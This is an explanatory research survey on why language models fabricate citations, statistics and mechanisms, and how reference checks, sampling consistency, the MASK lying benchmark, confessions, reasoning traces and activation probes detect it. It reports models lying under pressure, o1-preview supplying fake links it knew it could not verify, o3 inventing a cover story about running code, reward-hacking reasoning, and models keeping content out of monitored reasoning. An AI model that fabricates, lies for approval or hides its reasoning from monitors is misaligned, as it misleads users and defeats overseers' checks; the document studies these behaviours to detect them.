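Web search reduced faulty references much more reliably than it reduced claims that their sources didn't support. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2's sources still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that figure fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest the problem was partly that models could not open PDFs. These models are no longer the latest, and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates probably don't apply to ordinary use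 of current systems.

### Mechanisms that no single page confirms

Invented mechanisms are hard to check automatically because the false part is often the link between two true facts. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A program can confirm that he won and that he had the reputation, but this does not show that the win strengthened the reputation.

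If the program splits the sentence into those two facts, it doesn't check the link between them and gives full marks. If it keeps the sentence whole, it may find no page that states the connection, and so reject a true explanation. The clinic example has the same problem, because even if the clinic closed and the council withdrew its grant, the clinic could have closed for another reason.

Reading full documents should help, and Huang and colleagues included reversed causes among the errors they planted. However, they do not report separately how well their program detected reversed causes. In principle, a checker could treat the causal link as a separate claim and require evidence for it, but for many true mechanisms that evidence is spread across several papers.

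### False pages that confirm an invention

All these programs can accept a false claim if the source they check repeats it. Min and colleagues give an example in which Perplexity generated the claim that the film *Kick* had won its director several debut awards. The same claim appeared in a Wikipedia sentence, but a table there listed only one award, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. The human checkers marked the claim as unsupported, but a program that retrieved only the sentence would probably have accepted it.

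This was one of 30 errors that Min and colleagues examined, which is too few to show how common the problem is. The open web is probably worse than Wikipedia. Seo and colleagues rated whether each cited source was a suitable type for its subject, such as a health agency rather than a personal blog for a medical question, and judged 27.1% of citations unsuitable. The models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but only 8.0% of its citations were unsuitable. The Claude Haiku model they tested misrepresented 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations were unsuitable. A check that tests only whether sources support the claims would therefore favour the Claude model, despite its less suitable sources.

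A checker may also mark an invention as supported because a published source has repeated it, such as a book or newspaper that printed a false quotation. Requiring a second source helps only if that source did not copy the first. For quotations, a checker could require a recording, transcript or document from the original speaker. None of these evaluations measured how often false pages cause a checker to accept an invention.

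### Asking the model again

Sampling methods avoid searching altogether. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model will give consistent details about something it knows, and varying ones if it is making them up. They had GPT-3 write a passage on each of 238 topics, then generate 20 more passages on the same topic with more randomness. In one version of the method, a language model reads each extra passage and says whether it supports a given sentence from the original. The sentence's score is

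(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)/N

where N is the number of extra passages, and x is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for an unclear reply. A score near 1 suggests an invention.

The method outperformed checks based on the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own words. However, 73% of the sentences in the test contained some inaccuracy, so flags would be right much less often on a model that seldom invents details. The method could also flag a true detail, such as a little-known prize, if none of the other 20 passages mentions it.

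*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement between short answers. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, the method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If a model gives ten different birthdays for the same person in ten attempts, H is about 2.3. If it gives the same date every time, H is 0, even if two answers write the date differently. To apply this to a long answer, a program can turn each claim into a question and sample answers to it.

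Both methods detect inconsistency between samples rather than falsehood. If a model invented the same statistic in 19 out of 20 extra passages, the statistic's SelfCheckGPT score would be 0.05, which would make it look well established. A model could repeat an invention because one false answer is far more probable than the others, or because its training text contained a common mistake. Generating more samples would not help, since most would contain the same false detail.

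Training could make this problem worse. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models became more likely to select false facts that had appeared in rewarded answers. If training repeatedly rewarded the same invention, the model's samples would agree more often, making the invention harder to detect. Rewarding invented statistics in general, without favouring any one number, would leave more disagreement among the samples.

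The samples also need to come from separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits its method to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model may name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one attempt and a similar but incorrect one in the next. The paper excludes answers that are consistently wrong because of bad training data, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by inventing the same detail every time could therefore pass a test that compares repeated answers. Detecting the invention would take outside evidence or perhaps examining the model's internal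 activations.

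## Telling strategic fabrication from honest confabulation

Checking a detail against outside evidence can show that a model made it up, but not why. Claude's claim that Illingworth's paper found a 27% boost to memory has at least three possible explanations.

A model that invents a figure to support a wrong answer may be confabulating, in which case nothing inside it marks the figure as unfounded. It may instead be fabricating strategically, which means it represents the figure as unfounded but states it anyway to win acceptance. The remaining possibility is *indifference*, which means the figure's truth has no influence on whether the model states it.

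The idea of indifference comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. As DeVilling explains, Frankfurt's liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about making an impression. DeVilling counts a model's statement as bullshit if its confidence depends on the effect on the audience rather than on the evidence. This definition describes how a system produces statements, so it does not require the system to have intentions.

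In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks for code that uses a made-up software library called FastJSON. The model writes the code and adds that the library is significantly faster than the standard one. The example does not show whether the model invented this claim strategically or confabulated it honestly. A model could confabulate it just because libraries with "fast" in their names usually are fast.

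In their simplest forms, the explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Confabulation | Strategic fabrication | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same fact without pressure | The model repeats the detail or makes a new guess | The model withdraws the detail or admits it has no source | The answer depends on what the new question seems to call for |
| Strengthen the incentive to persuade | Little change | More invention, especially where nobody is likely to check | More pleasing details, equally often whether true or false |
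| Read the written reasoning | The detail appears as a fact | The reasoning may note that the detail has no basis | The reasoning does not consider whether the detail is true |
| Read the internal activations | Real and invented details look alike | A signal separates them and affects what the model states | A signal may separate them but has no effect on what the model states |

Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *AI Deception* (2025) doesn't require evidence of intent. It treats invented content as a form of deception if users' false beliefs reliably benefit the model, but not if any benefit is a coincidence. If training that rewards approval had reinforced a habit of inventing statistics, that habit could count as deception under the second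 definition even if the model never considered any of the statistics false.

### Asking again without pressure

If a model states something under pressure but contradicts it once the pressure is gone, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the original statement. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a four-step test on this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

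1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement, without telling it to lie.
2. Neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two more questions test whether its answers to related questions are consistent.
3. A language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims.
4. The program records a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts a consistent belief. It does not count evasions as lies, or cases where the neutral answers show no consistent belief.

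The table shows results for four of the models they tested, all now several generations old.

| Model | Lied in a single attempt | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.5% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but also lied more. Small models lied less partly because they have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out cases where a model had no consistent belief, the link between computing power and lying in a single attempt weakened but did not disappear. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain these falsehoods.

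Some models lie much less often than others. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives MASK honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

MASK covers some fabricated details, since one of its six types of pressure prompt tests whether models invent or manipulate statistics. But its prompts make a false statement useful for the task. A model that writes a misleading press statement may be doing what its user wants, whereas Illingworth asked only for a summary. MASK's rates therefore do not show how often the details that models invent in everyday use are strategic.

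The bigger problem is that a model may have no belief about the detail. Suppose someone asked Claude several times, in neutral terms, what Illingworth's paper found about memory. If it consistently replied that the paper did not measure memory, the 27% would contradict its belief. If it replied 27% every time, the figure would be an honest error. But if it gave 12%, then 31%, then said it didn't know, the program would record "no belief" and no lie. Yet we would expect an indifferent model to state precise figures without any belief about them. A model could also represent that it has no basis for a figure without believing that the figure is false.

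*Telling FIBS* (2026) has the same gap. It looks only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, but acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something.

Researchers can also ask the model about its answer afterwards. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether it had lied, its reply matched their verdict in 83.6% of cases. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut.

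*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 trained this way, averaged over five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. In 11% of cases it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, and in 42.2% it neither hallucinated nor confessed. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases without one.

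A model can often flag an invented detail when asked. But it may detect the invention only when it rereads the finished answer, which can reveal problems that were not apparent during writing. Confessions also cover only faults the model can detect, so they would miss confabulation that leaves no sign.

### Changing the incentive

Invented details that help a model are not necessarily strategic. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a program that flips two coins. The first determines whether it prints "I will" or "I will not" trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it prints that it will or will not tell the user. With fair coins, a quarter of its outputs state that it will make the trade and not tell the user, although nothing in the program is deceptive.

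A model that invented figures at random would sometimes invent one that supports its answer, so a better test is whether the inventions favour the model's interests more often than chance would predict. They did in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where the trained assistant's guesses almost always favoured what the shopper wanted.

Random error can't explain that pattern, but strategic fabrication and indifference both can. In the shop results, the assistant claimed the feature more often when its table gave no value (84.5%) than when the table listed the feature as absent (67.9%). This is a clue against complete indifference, which would make the rates equal. The truth had some influence on the assistant, but much too little to prevent most of the false claims.

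The booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues is a clearer case of a model contradicting information it had, since its input included the error message. But training could have taught it to confirm every booking, regardless of errors. To test this, researchers could compare its replies after failed and successful bookings. If the assistant added more reassuring detail after failures, the error message would be influencing what it invented.

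Naboulsi's results with prompts that let the models express uncertainty are some evidence against pure confabulation, because they suggest that the models had a usable sign that they lacked a source. But the results don't show that the models ignored that sign to gain approval.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they admit there that they can't do what the user asked. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a test in which OpenAI researchers asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for a brownie recipe with online references. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that it could not open web addresses, but it gave the user plausible fake links instead of saying so.

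OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1-preview, a safety report published with the model, estimated that in 0.38% of the responses examined, the model gave false information and its reasoning contained some evidence that it was aware of this. Most of these cases involved requests for references that the model could not look up. The rate is approximate because an automated monitor identified the cases.

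Such cases are the best available evidence that models sometimes invent support even when they represent it as unfounded. Why they do this is less certain. The model may have been trying to satisfy a rater, or it may have supplied links only because the user asked for them.

A 2025 report by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, shows how hard it is to establish why a model fabricates details. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code to answer questions, although it had no tool for running code. When users challenged it, it defended the claim with more invented details, such as having miscopied a number from another window. Transluce suggested a more innocent cause for what looks like a cover-up. The model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record to consult and may have made up a plausible explanation.

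A model's reasoning can also reveal a motive that isn't tied to any particular fabrication. Naboulsi summarises a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks they had chosen because they were vulnerable to reward hacking. They flagged reasoning about how to please the grader in 27% of episodes, yet on many standard tests the model seemed as well behaved overall as it had been before the training. The result shows that training on such tasks can produce approval-seeking reasoning, but Qi and colleagues did not study citations, so it does not show that this reasoning causes fake references.

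If a model's written reasoning admits to inventing a detail, that is fairly strong evidence of strategic fabrication, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence of honest confabulation. Inventing a percentage takes only a few tokens and no planning, so a model has little need to write about it first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, warned that monitoring written reasoning misses some misbehaviour and might stop working as models change.

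The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models hide their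 reasoning in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI acknowledges that these abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. But they make a reasoning trace that shows no intent to deceive even weaker evidence that an invented figure was an honest mistake.

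### Reading the internal activations

At each layer of its network, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability, such as the probability that a token belongs to an invented name:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and b, and uses σ to convert the total into a probability. For example, if the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and b is −1, the total is 1 and the probability is 73%. Real probes use thousands of activations. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged.

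The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen invented detail a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the best-known success, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) obtained an AUROC of 0.993 with a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe needed very little training data. It used the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to being asked whether it was a helpful AI.

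Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on the model they had trained with RLHF. They replaced the simple probe with a small neural network and tested many settings, but even the best did little better than guessing. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent.

The RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its wrong answers were wrong, as we would expect if it was confabulating. Alternatively, the probe may detect the switch the sleeper agent makes between normal and harmful behaviour when it sees its trigger. A model that has learned one persuasive style for both right and wrong answers has no such switch. The result therefore shows that the probe's success on deliberately trained deception doesn't carry over to this model, but the model may still have had a relevant signal.

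Naboulsi's first probe failed in a similar way, though a later attempt succeeded. The first probe learned to separate true from false statements on general knowledge and science. It scored 0.947 on new statements of the same kind, but only 0.434 on 4,587 citations that Tülu 3 8B had written, about half of them fabricated. That was no better than probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, and trying other layers of the model did not help.

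A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. To check whether it was merely detecting hard questions, Naboulsi tested a probe trained to estimate question difficulty. That probe scored only 0.522 at separating fabricated from real citations, so difficulty, at least as measured here, does not explain the result. The experiment used a compressed copy of one small model, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

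Whether a statement is true and whether a cited source exists are different properties, so a probe for one may not detect the other. A citation such as "Smith (2014)" isn't true or false in the way that "water boils at 100°C at sea level" is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues, for the same reason, that researchers should build separate probes for particular kinds of deception.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They had models write detailed answers on many subjects, then had Claude, with web search, label each name, date or reference as supported or not. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87, and a version that also slightly modified the model scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, scored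 0.71. The probe doesn't need repeated answers, so it can flag an invention while the model is still writing.

The detection method is not yet reliable enough to use alone. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the better version caught about 72% of unsupported ones. If 3% of details were invented, only about 18% of its flags would be right. The method also checks for single invented items, so it can miss a false mechanism that links two real things.

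The labels are also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them but wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues also labelled details with too little evidence as hallucinated. Real but little-known names would often get that label, so the probe may partly detect obscurity.

### Why a signal is not the same as knowledge

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to invention, but not that the model uses it. Many invented names are rare, for example, so a probe could do well by detecting rarity. Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model knows its citations are fake.

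Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text that other models had written, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their results on the original model's text. The model reading this text didn't write it, so its activations can't contain the writer's intention to deceive. The probes more likely detect whether the reading model recognises the name or date.

These probes read the activations at the tokens of the detail itself, and the model computes those activations after choosing the tokens. The signal could therefore result from the invention rather than precede it. Some earlier work predicted hallucinations before the model had written them, but Obeso and colleagues note that this approach was unproven on long, open-ended answers.

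To find out whether a signal affects what a model states, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. Obeso and colleagues cite two studies that did this and found internal features that track whether a model is familiar with a name. These features affect whether the model tries to answer or declines.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to decline questions about people, but features that respond to familiar names suppress that tendency. This can produce a wrong answer when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous paper that he did not write. This is a mechanism for honest confabulation, because the familiar name was a misleading sign that the model could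 answer.

In an example from the same paper, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model could not compute the cosine but stated that it was 0.8. The researchers traced this value to the user's suggestion and found that the model had worked backwards from 4 to get it.

The 0.8 is a made-up detail that serves only to support an answer. It depended on the suggestion rather than on the cosine, which fits well with indifference to the truth. Strategic fabrication would also require the model to represent 0.8 as unfounded, and the example does not show that it did.

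Researchers can also push a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B and raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. So internal representations can affect how often a model contradicts its beliefs. But the score probably counts evasion as honest, because the initial 53.6% is close to the 55.1% of cases in which Ren and colleagues found that the same model did not lie. Some of the improvement may therefore come from evasion rather than truthful answers.

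The gains were smaller for invented statistics than for known facts. This may be because steering a model towards its beliefs does little when it has no belief about the statistic, or because the steering method worked less well on prompts unlike those used to develop it.

### Consequences for remedies

The right remedy for fabricated details depends on their cause. *AI Deception* recommends better calibration and data for hallucination, but adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance for deception.

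If a model confabulates, giving it search tools or training it to recognise the limits of its knowledge should help. If it fabricates strategically, more knowledge leaves the incentive in place, and the MASK results suggest that more knowledgeable models may have more beliefs to contradict. If it is indifferent, developers need to make the reward depend on the truth. DeVilling proposes comparing how confident an answer sounds with how much evidence supports it:

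Φ = confidence / evidence

A value near 1 would mean the wording matches the evidence, and a much higher value would mean the model is overclaiming. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the evidence term well, so this is a principle rather than a usable reward.

Internal signals could help even if they don't settle whether the model knows anything. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B from answering whenever their probe's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised the share of attempted questions it got right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. They also report, only anecdotally, that some versions of the probe that modified the model made it more willing to admit uncertainty.

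Using such a probe as a training reward is riskier. The model might learn to stop inventing details, or it might learn to invent ones the probe misses. In the second case, developers would lose a useful check without knowing it.

A fact-checking reward like the one Chen and colleagues used penalises an unsupported claim whatever produced it, so developers do not first need to establish whether the model is fabricating strategically or confabulating. But a model that fabricates strategically is more likely to switch to details that the checker cannot look up. Researchers could test for this by checking only references during training, then counting the other kinds of invented detail. A rise in those would be evidence that the reward had led the model to invent other details instead, but researchers would still need to examine its reasoning or activations to tell a strategy from a learned habit.
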